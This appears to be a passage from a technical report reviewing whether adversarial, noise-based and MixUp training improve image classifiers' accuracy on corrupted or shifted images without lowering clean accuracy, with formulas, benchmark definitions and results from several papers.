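# Does training on high-entropy or adversarially perturbed samples improve robustness to distribution shift without lowering clean accuracy?

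## What is being asked, and how is it measured?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfinch" or "shovel". It learns from a training set of labelled pictures, and its developers usually judge it on a test set of pictures from the same source that they held back from training. In use, cameras shake, frost covers the lens, and people submit drawings where the developers collected photographs. Any such difference between the training pictures and the pictures people later give the classifier is a distribution shift. A classifier that does well on the test set often loses much of its accuracy under such a shift. This report covers shifts in which the pictures change but the rule that connects a picture to its correct label stays the same.

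One family of methods for improving robustness to distribution shift changes the training samples and leaves the architecture mostly alone. Some of these methods distort each sample in the direction that most raises the model's error. Others blend samples together, or select the samples on which the model's predictions are least certain. Their developers hope that training on difficult images will make the network more accurate on unfamiliar ones, but it may also make the network less accurate on ordinary images. Whether a method improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what one measures.

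### Three kinds of accuracy

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out the relevant quantities side by side. Let $f$ be the classifier and let $(x, y)$ be a picture and its label from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that supplied the training data. Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the probability of a correct answer on unmodified test pictures:

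$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(x)=y).$$

Accuracy under distribution shift replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with some other source. If the shift consists of a set $C$ of image corruptions, such as blur or fog, the quantity is an average over them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\right].$$

Adversarial accuracy is a worst case. An attacker who knows the classifier may add a small change $\delta$ to each picture, and the model scores only if its answer survives every change up to a size $\varepsilon$:

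$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(x+\delta)=y \text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon).$$

Accuracy on corrupted images can differ greatly from accuracy under attack, because an attacker adapts to the network and a corruption such as fog does not. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained an ordinary network that reached 95.1% clean accuracy on a set of small images and 74.6% on corrupted copies of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the same set of images to train a network to resist attacks. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and its accuracy still fell to 45.8% under their strongest attack.

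Papers use "robustness" to mean different things. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that much of the literature used it as a synonym for "adversarial robustness", while Enomoto (2024), in *EntProp*, uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy on corrupted images, with no attacker involved. A claim that a method "improves robustness" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of the formulas it refers to.

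### Prediction entropy

A classifier outputs a probability for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest one. Prediction entropy condenses these probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty, the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $C$ is now the number of classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Take three classes. The confident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046, or about 0.11 nats. The hesitant prediction (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has about 1.09, just short of the maximum, ln 3 or about 1.10, which only equal probabilities reach. The maximum grows with the number of classes, to about 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand, so raw entropies from different datasets do not compare directly.

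Entropy can be computed without a label, but the loss, which training minimizes, requires one. The usual cross-entropy loss for a single sample is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. Suppose the model outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the correct class is the second. The entropy is 0.11 whichever class is correct, but the loss is about 4.6. A confident mistake is therefore a hard sample with low entropy, and a method that selects high-entropy samples will miss it.

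### Adversarial perturbations and how to compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to raise the model's loss. "Small" needs a definition. For a picture $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, Kireev and colleagues write the set of permitted changes as

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}.$$

The first condition keeps the perturbed image inside the ε-ball, the region within distance ε (the perturbation radius) of the original, and the second keeps the pixel values in the valid range. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the "ball" is a box in which each value can change by up to ε independently. Under the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 in some papers is the same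 radius as ε = 8/255 in others.

Adversarial training fits the network to perturbed samples that keep their original labels. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is a search for the permitted change that most increases the loss $L$. The outer minimisation adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the loss small even under that change. The inner problem has no closed-form solution for a deep network, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD takes steps that increase the loss here. For the ℓ∞ norm, the procedure is as follows.

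1. Start from the picture plus a random change within the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives for each value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in its direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project: return any value that has left the box, or the legal range, to the nearest edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

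On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8. A pixel of value 100 might start at 105. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes a single step of length ε from the clean picture, so it needs one gradient instead of seven.

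PGD may miss the worst point in the box, so measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Mądry and colleagues checked how much it misses by restarting the search 100,000 times from random points around a handful of pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is fairly good evidence that gradient methods seldom find a point much worse than those PGD found, though it cannot exclude an isolated one.

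Why such small changes do damage is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and decides by its sign. A perturbation moves the score by $w^\top\delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the largest possible increase comes from setting $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and then

$$w^\top\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The sum grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (three colours per pixel). If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017.

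Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap in deep networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size is a different treatment, and it left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

Adversarial samples don't always have high entropy, either. The ordinary network in that experiment gave its wrong answers with an average confidence of 97.6%, which implies low entropy. Enomoto used much smaller perturbations on natural images and found that PGD raised entropy. A plausible explanation is that a small perturbation leaves a sample near the boundary between classes, where entropy is high, while a large one moves it well into the wrong class, where entropy is low again.

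### MixUp

MixUp raises uncertainty without any attack. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training samples at random and average both the pictures and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α = 1, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. When α is small, most mixtures lie close to one of the two originals. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and values from 0.2 to 0.4 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. On ImageNet, they found that large values of α led to underfitting.

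A picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has the label (0.7, 0.3), whose entropy is about 0.61 nats, compared with zero for an unmixed label. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label, so training moves the network's predictions on mixed pictures towards those proportions. If the mixing weights are drawn uniformly, the label entropy for two different classes averages 0.5 nats. The label for a mix of two pictures from the same class still has zero entropy, and Zhang and colleagues report that mixing only within classes did not give the gains of the full method.

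MixUp also changes the problem that the network solves. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two possible inputs, −1 and 1, whose labels are positive a quarter and three quarters of the time, respectively. The ordinary solution matches both frequencies. Mixed inputs fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and their average label follows a straight line. The ordinary solution does not follow that line, so it does not minimise the MixUp objective. The mathematics does not establish whether such a change of objective lowers clean accuracy.

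### Batch normalisation

Networks train on small groups of samples called mini-batches, and many image networks contain layers that rescale their internal signals using the statistics of the current group. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced these layers. For each feature, a layer computes the mean μ and variance σ² over the mini-batch (in a convolutional network, over all positions in the pictures too) and transforms every value $u$ into

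$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

The scale γ and shift β are learned parameters. The ϵ in this formula is a small constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the perturbation radius. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 in a batch of four, its mean is 3 and its variance 3.5, and the values become roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 before scaling and shifting. At test time the layer uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance for the whole training population, so the output for one picture doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

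During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the whole batch, so adding perturbed samples changes how clean ones are normalised. If a feature averages 0 on clean pictures and 4 on perturbed ones, an even mixture has a mean of 2, which is right for neither. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposed auxiliary batch normalisation to address this. The method adds a second set of normalisation layers that handles only the perturbed samples during training, and the developer removes these layers at test time.

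### The test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of common corruption to the ImageNet validation images. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as heavy JPEG compression, and each comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions in all. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10. Under the benchmark's rules, researchers should not train on the test corruptions but may use other distortions. The two can still overlap. For example, a model trained with added Gaussian noise has already been trained on part of the noise category. Kireev and colleagues point out that most of these corruptions, measured in ℓp distance, lie far outside the tiny perturbation balls used in adversarial training. It is therefore not obvious in advance that such training should help with them.

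Stylized-ImageNet is also synthetic. An algorithm repaints each photograph in another style, which destroys local texture and preserves overall shape.

ImageNet-A contains real, unperturbed photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 of the ImageNet classes and kept only those that two versions of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, both misclassified while giving the correct class no more than 15% confidence. For dragonflies, this filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, and the team picked 80 by hand from a shortlist of those. The full set has 7,500 pictures. They estimate human accuracy at about 90%. ResNet-50 does badly because the pictures were selected for its mistakes, but networks that had no part in the filtering also do badly, such as DenseNet-121, which gets about 2% right.

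ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 renditions (such as toys) of ImageNet objects, also in 200 classes. Scores on either set should be compared with clean accuracy on that set's 200 classes, because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among the full thousand. PACS is named for its four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers typically train on three and test on the fourth. All three collections show natural shifts, meaning the differences come from how people made or gathered the pictures, not from algorithmic distortion.

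### Mean corruption error

The simplest summary of ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C is corruption accuracy, the plain average over all types and severities. ImageNet papers more often report the mean corruption error (mCE), which allows for some corruptions being harder than others. For each type $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

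$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

Authors multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. The table shows the calculation for two corruption types, using invented error rates.

| Corruption | Model's errors, severities 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | AlexNet's errors (%) | Sum | Corruption error |
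|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 200 | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 400 | 50 |
| Fog | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 200 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 250 | 80 |

The model's average error is 40% on both corruption types, but fog raises its mCE more because AlexNet's error is lower on fog. The mCE over the two types is 65.

A network can have a lower mCE because its clean error is lower, even if it doesn't degrade more gracefully. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the original benchmark, far better than AlexNet, but its clean error was also lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted clean error before taking the ratio, the advantage disappeared. Published values also vary with pipeline details, according to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020). Xie and colleagues list a ResNet-50 at 74.8, almost two points better than the original figure. Small differences between papers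 are therefore weak evidence, and comparisons within one paper are more reliable.

### What would count as no loss of clean accuracy

A fair test trains two networks with the same architecture, data and budget, one with the method and one without, and reports how much the results vary between runs.

The measured effect of a training method on clean accuracy can depend heavily on how long the models train. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with and without MixUp. After 90 epochs (passes through the training data), clean error was 23.3% with MixUp and 23.5% without it, a difference of 0.2 points. After 200 epochs, it was 22.1% with MixUp and 23.6% without it, a difference of 1.5 points.

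Methods trained for the same number of epochs can also use different amounts of computation. By Enomoto's count, Xie and colleagues' scheme with a five-step attack takes seven times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Comparing a method with a baseline trained for the same number of epochs tests whether it helps at all, but testing whether it is worth the extra computation requires a baseline given the same amount. The budget also includes tuning. Kireev and colleagues searched over the main setting of every method they compared, including the simple ones.

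Variation between runs limits how small a difference in accuracy an experiment can detect. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained the same MNIST network with five random seeds and got an error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. Enomoto averaged three runs on the smaller datasets but did not repeat the ImageNet experiments. When a method appears not to lower clean accuracy, the useful figure is the largest drop that could be hidden by this variation. For example, three runs that vary by half a percentage point cannot rule out a drop of a few tenths of a point.

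Clean and corruption accuracy have to be reported separately, because a combined score hides the trade-off between them. Enomoto, for example, ranks methods by the harmonic mean of the two. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 50% corruption accuracy scores 61.5 on that measure, and one with 78% and 53% scores 63.1, so the second network ranks higher even though its clean accuracy is two points lower.

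## Does ordinary adversarial training help on corrupted images, and what does it cost?

Two early tests had opposite results. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10-C. It got 80.9% right, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two released adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. Accuracy fell with adversarial training, from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the deeper ResNet-152.

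The two tests' results are more alike for individual corruption types than on average. In both, adversarial training reduced accuracy most on fog and contrast (a corruption that reduces the differences between light and dark). The accuracy of the ResNet-152 in the second test fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast. These two of the fifteen types account for about half of the ten-point loss on each ImageNet network. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast, but large gains on noise outweighed these losses. Ford and colleagues used a slightly different set of corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. Outside the three noise types in their set, average accuracy rose by only about one point, from 80.7% to 81.8%.

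### The perturbation radius

Kireev and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons had used released networks without adjusting the radius ε, so they trained their own networks and tuned ε. In the main experiments, they trained ResNet-18s, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. They chose ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, because searching over radii on the full dataset would have taken too much compute. On CIFAR-10 they tried seven ℓ∞ radii, from 0.1/255 to 16/255, and eight ℓ2 radii, from 0.01 to 1. Every training sample was adversarial. For small radii they computed the perturbation in a single gradient step. At 8/255 they used ten PGD steps, because single-step training at large radii can produce a network that resists only single-step attacks.

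On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at ε = 1/255 raised corruption accuracy from 74.6% to 82.7%, but training at 8/255, the radius Mądry and colleagues had used, lowered it slightly, to 73.8%. The ℓ2 results follow the same pattern. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities, for some of the radii.

| ℓ2 radius | All 15 types | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
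|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 74.6 | 47.1 | 56.6 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 93.2 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 93.0 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 90.2 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak to two opposing effects of a larger radius. It makes the network less sensitive to small changes, but it also lowers clean accuracy, and past some point that loss lowers corruption accuracy too. The best radius depends on the corruption, and is about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise (isolated black and white pixels). The researchers chose the radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could make the result look better than it is. When they chose it again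 using four extra corruptions, they got the same radius in every case but one, and in that case the test score did not change.

At the radii that maximised accuracy on corrupted images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 93.3% with the ℓ∞ norm and to 93.6% with the ℓ2 norm. A smaller radius may reduce this loss. At ε = 0.01, average accuracy on corrupted images was already 3.6 points higher than with ordinary training, while accuracy on brightened images was only 0.1 points lower. Accuracy on brightened images is usually close to clean accuracy, so this suggests a smaller loss but doesn't measure it directly.

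On ImageNet-100, adversarial training barely changed accuracy on either clean or corrupted images. Ordinary training gave 86.6% clean and 47.5% corruption accuracy, compared with 86.5% and 47.7% for the best ℓ∞ network and 86.3% and 48.4% for the best ℓ2 network. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a clean difference of 0.3 points on a hundred classes is 15 pictures, too few to establish a loss of clean accuracy. The results also barely establish a gain on corrupted images. The ℓ2 network was slightly worse than the ordinary one at the mildest severity (70.1% against 70.9%) and better at the harshest (27.9% against 25.4%).

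The radius explains much of the disagreement, since a network trained at a large radius can lose accuracy on corrupted pictures even where a smaller radius would have produced a gain. It doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues tested gained 4.6 points after training at 8/255, while the ResNet-18 trained at that radius lost almost a point. Kireev and colleagues attribute this difference to the architecture and other training settings. When they trained the wider network from the earlier test, a WRN-28-10, with a tuned radius, its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ perturbations and 85.5% with ℓ2. The radius also doesn't explain the difference between datasets. Tuning it turned a loss into a gain of eight or nine points on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-100 even the best radius gained less than one. A smaller radius would probably have avoided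 much of the ten-point loss in the two ImageNet networks, but there is little reason to expect that it would have produced a gain as large as on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training also changes the network's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, this error fell from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training, but on clean images it rose from 2.9% to 3.7%. On corrupted ImageNet-100 images, ℓ2 training lowered the calibration error slightly, from 10.0% to 9.4%, while ℓ∞ training raised it to 12.4%.

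### Why resistance to tiny changes helps against large ones

The best ℓ2 radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was 0.1. Gaussian noise at the severities in CIFAR-10-C moves an image an ℓ2 distance of 2.2 to 5.3, so the training improves accuracy on perturbations much larger than those it used. Ford and colleagues had offered a geometric reason to expect this for noise.

Take a linear classifier and a picture at distance $d$ from the boundary where its answer becomes wrong. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the answer, and that part is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the error rate in noise is

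$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 picture is much further from the original, at $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. So if a model gets 1% of these noisy pictures wrong, it also makes a mistake within about 0.23 of the original, which an attacker can find. Conversely, if training moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.33 away, the error rate in the same noise falls from 1% to about 0.05%.

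Ford and colleagues compared the noise level at which a network has a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest mistake PGD could find. Most test pictures lay close to the linear prediction, even though deep networks are not linear. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any network. It implies that if the error rate μ on noisy pictures is below one half, the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest mistake is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so a network can't resist attacks around noisy pictures unless it also makes few errors on them.

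The argument applies directly only to Gaussian noise, not to blur or fog. The measured gains fit this limit fairly well. Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations raised the CIFAR-10-C average by 8.8 points, and the three noise types account for about 5.8 of those points. The average on the other twelve types still rose, from 80.1% to 83.8%.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy even on noisy images, as it did on MNIST. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was less accurate than an ordinary one in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%) and in pepper noise, which blacks out pixels (27.5% against 81.4%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white, which lets a network resist small changes by thresholding its input. Its decision boundary is then far from a plane. Rusak and colleagues saw the same decline on a corrupted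 version of MNIST. MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to how adversarial training affects accuracy on corrupted photographs.

Flattening the loss to first order around each image explains at most part of the gain from adversarial training. To first order, the worst ℓ2 change of size ε raises the loss by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$, so if flattening were the full explanation, penalising the size of this gradient should have nearly the same effect. Kireev and colleagues trained a network with this penalty and tuned its strength. It reached 78.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training.

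### Gaussian noise as a rival

If much of the benefit is resistance to noise, then adding random noise to the training pictures may do as well. It also needs no extra gradient computation. The objective replaces the worst case by an average:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on noisy images, using a tuned noise level. Adding noise to every training image gave 92.5% accuracy on clean images and 80.5% on corrupted ones. Adding it to only half of each batch raised these to 93.2% and 85.0%. Half-batch noise did better on corrupted images than ℓ2 adversarial training, which reached 83.4%, but had 0.4 points lower clean accuracy.

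Training with noise on every picture does worse because the network overfits to one noise level. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the squared length of a Gaussian noise vector is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, so it hardly varies between draws. At σ = 0.05 the length is about 2.77, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Every training picture therefore sits on a thin shell around its original, and nothing in the objective controls the loss inside that shell, where the clean picture is. Kireev and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the loss on 1,000 test pictures while varying σ from 0 to 0.1. For the network trained with noise on every picture, the loss was lowest just below the training level of 0.05 and rose on both sides, even as the pictures got cleaner. Keeping half of each batch clean largely fixed this.

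Adversarial training did not have this problem, and mixing clean images into its batches did not help. This is probably because its perturbations are small. They have length 0.1, while the noise vectors have length 2.77 or more, and a network that fits images 0.1 away from the originals is unlikely to misclassify the originals.

The 85.0% overstates how well half-batch noise handles unseen corruptions, because Gaussian noise is itself a test corruption and training on it also helps with the other noise types. On CIFAR-10, averaged over the twelve non-noise corruptions, half-batch noise gets 83.9% and ℓ2 adversarial training gets 83.8%, both about 3.7 points above ordinary training. The lead of half-batch noise therefore comes almost entirely from the three noise types.

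On the larger images of ImageNet-100, adding noise to half of each batch raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 55.2%, whereas adversarial training had gained less than a point. The noise also lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points, to 83.8%. Adding noise to every image again failed, giving 46.7% on corruptions. Half-batch noise only partly removed the bump in the network's loss at σ = 0.2, where the loss was still about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

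Rusak and colleagues got a similar gain on the full ImageNet with much less compute. They continued training a finished ResNet-50 at a low learning rate, with noise on half of each batch. At σ = 0.5, corruption accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Most of that gain comes from the overlap between the training noise and the noise corruptions in the test, but accuracy on the other corruptions still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Training from scratch gave worse results. Drawing σ from five lower levels gave 45.2% on the non-noise corruptions, less than the single well-chosen level.

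The same team then trained on adversarial noise that was not specific to each picture. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise separately for each pixel, so the noise cannot form shapes. A scaling step fixes the noise's overall magnitude. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier versions so that the classifier does not lose robustness to it. The team also regularly replaced the generator with a new one trained from scratch.

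This adversarial noise training left clean accuracy at 76.0%. It reached 47.7% accuracy on the non-noise corruptions, only slightly more than the 47.1% from training on plain Gaussian noise with a well-chosen σ. It improved robustness to noise much more. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to make the network misclassify an image rose from 39.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 74.8 with plain noise training and 136.7 with adversarial noise training.

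Published gains from noise training also depend on how the test images were stored. The public ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and compression adds faint artefacts. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network with noise and tested it on Gaussian noise at the highest severity. It classified 57% of images correctly when they applied the noise in memory and 10% when they used the public files. The average gain from noise training also fell, from 7.6 points to 3.9 on the public files. Rusak and colleagues used the public files, so the two groups' figures are not directly comparable.

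### Fog and contrast

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions at every radius in the table above, and so does noise training on CIFAR-10. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. Adding one wave at a time, at a fixed strength, to the test pictures and recording the error rate shows how sensitive a network is to each frequency.

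The ordinary network was highly sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive at high frequencies but more sensitive at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that both methods bias a network towards low-frequency information.

It is not hard to see why noise would do this. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all of them, so noise drowns the fine detail first. A network that has to classify noisy pictures does better by relying on what is left. Fog and contrast disturb exactly that part. Lowering the contrast of a picture $x$ with mean brightness $m$ to a fraction $c$ gives

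$$x' = m + c\,(x-m), \qquad x'-x = -(1-c)\,(x-m).$$

The change at each pixel is proportional to that pixel's difference from the picture's mean, so it has the same mix of frequencies as the picture, mostly low ones. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is also mostly low-frequency.

Some of the radius data support this account. At ε = 0.01, accuracy has already dropped by 4.1 points on contrast and 1.8 points on fog, but it has hardly changed on brightness. A general loss of accuracy would have lowered all three, so the damage looks specific to contrast and fog.

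*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that when Yin and colleagues trained with random changes to the low-frequency components, low-frequency robustness did not improve and fog accuracy got worse. This result fits less well with the idea that the network simply swaps one kind of sensitivity for another, because training on low-frequency disturbances should then protect it against fog. The paper's explanation is that the changes destroy the statistics of natural pictures.

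Brightness also fits the theory poorly. Brightening a whole picture evenly is the lowest-frequency change possible, and at the highest severity it moves CIFAR-10 pictures further than fog does (12.95 against 10.20 in ℓ2 distance). Yet at ε = 0.1, accuracy is down by 1.3 points on brightness and by 11 on fog. Frequency content alone cannot explain this difference. Fog and contrast both shrink the differences between parts of the picture, which even brightening does not do. That may matter more than frequency, but none of these experiments separates the two.

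The results on blur also don't fit a pure frequency explanation. Blur removes high frequencies, so a network that relies on them less should cope better. In the ResNet-18 experiments, accuracy improved on all four blur types at the best ℓ2 radius. But in the ImageNet networks that Rusak and colleagues tested, adversarial training lowered accuracy on defocus blur from 38.7% to 21.4% for ResNet-50 and from 45.1% to 22.1% for ResNet-152. The ResNet-50 also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy, which must explain part of its fall, but the ResNet-152 lost 23 points on defocus blur and only 12 on brightness.

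The amount of accuracy lost on fog and contrast also depends on the details of the test and the method. Noise training lowered an Inception network's fog accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% when Ford and colleagues applied the fog in memory. The difference disappeared on the public JPEG files, probably because compression artefacts hurt the ordinary network more. When Kireev and colleagues gave perturbed samples their own normalisation layers, fog accuracy stayed at 88.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's, although contrast accuracy still fell to 68.6%. The Fourier account describes well the direction in which noise training and small-radius adversarial training shift a network's robustness, but it is less useful for predicting how a given network will do on a given corruption.

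### Perturbations within a perceptual distance

The ℓ2 norm is a crude measure of how different two pictures look. On CIFAR-10-C, the elastic distortion gets smaller in ℓ2 distance as its severity rises, from 7.37 to 4.76. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training with learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares two pictures by the internal signals they produce in a neural network:

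$$D(x,x')=\sqrt{w_1\,\|h_1(x)-h_1(x')\|^2+w_2\,\|h_2(x)-h_2(x')\|^2+\dots}$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for image $x$, and the sum runs over the layers used. LPIPS uses weights $w_l$ fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike. This distance tracks a standard network's error rate across corruption severities better than ℓ2 distance does, except on noise.

Searching for the worst picture within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the distance depends on a network and has no simple projection step. The team's shortcut, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), perturbs the layer outputs directly, without requiring that a real picture could produce them. One update works as follows.

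1. Run the pictures through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and to the outputs of several chosen layers.
2. At each of these places, add a change of fixed length $\varepsilon_l$ in the direction of the gradient.
3. Run the network again with all the changes in place, and adjust its weights to lower the resulting loss.

Training this way on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training and 1.3 hours for ℓ2 adversarial training. An earlier method that follows the LPIPS constraint more closely took 9.4 hours and did worse on corrupted images.

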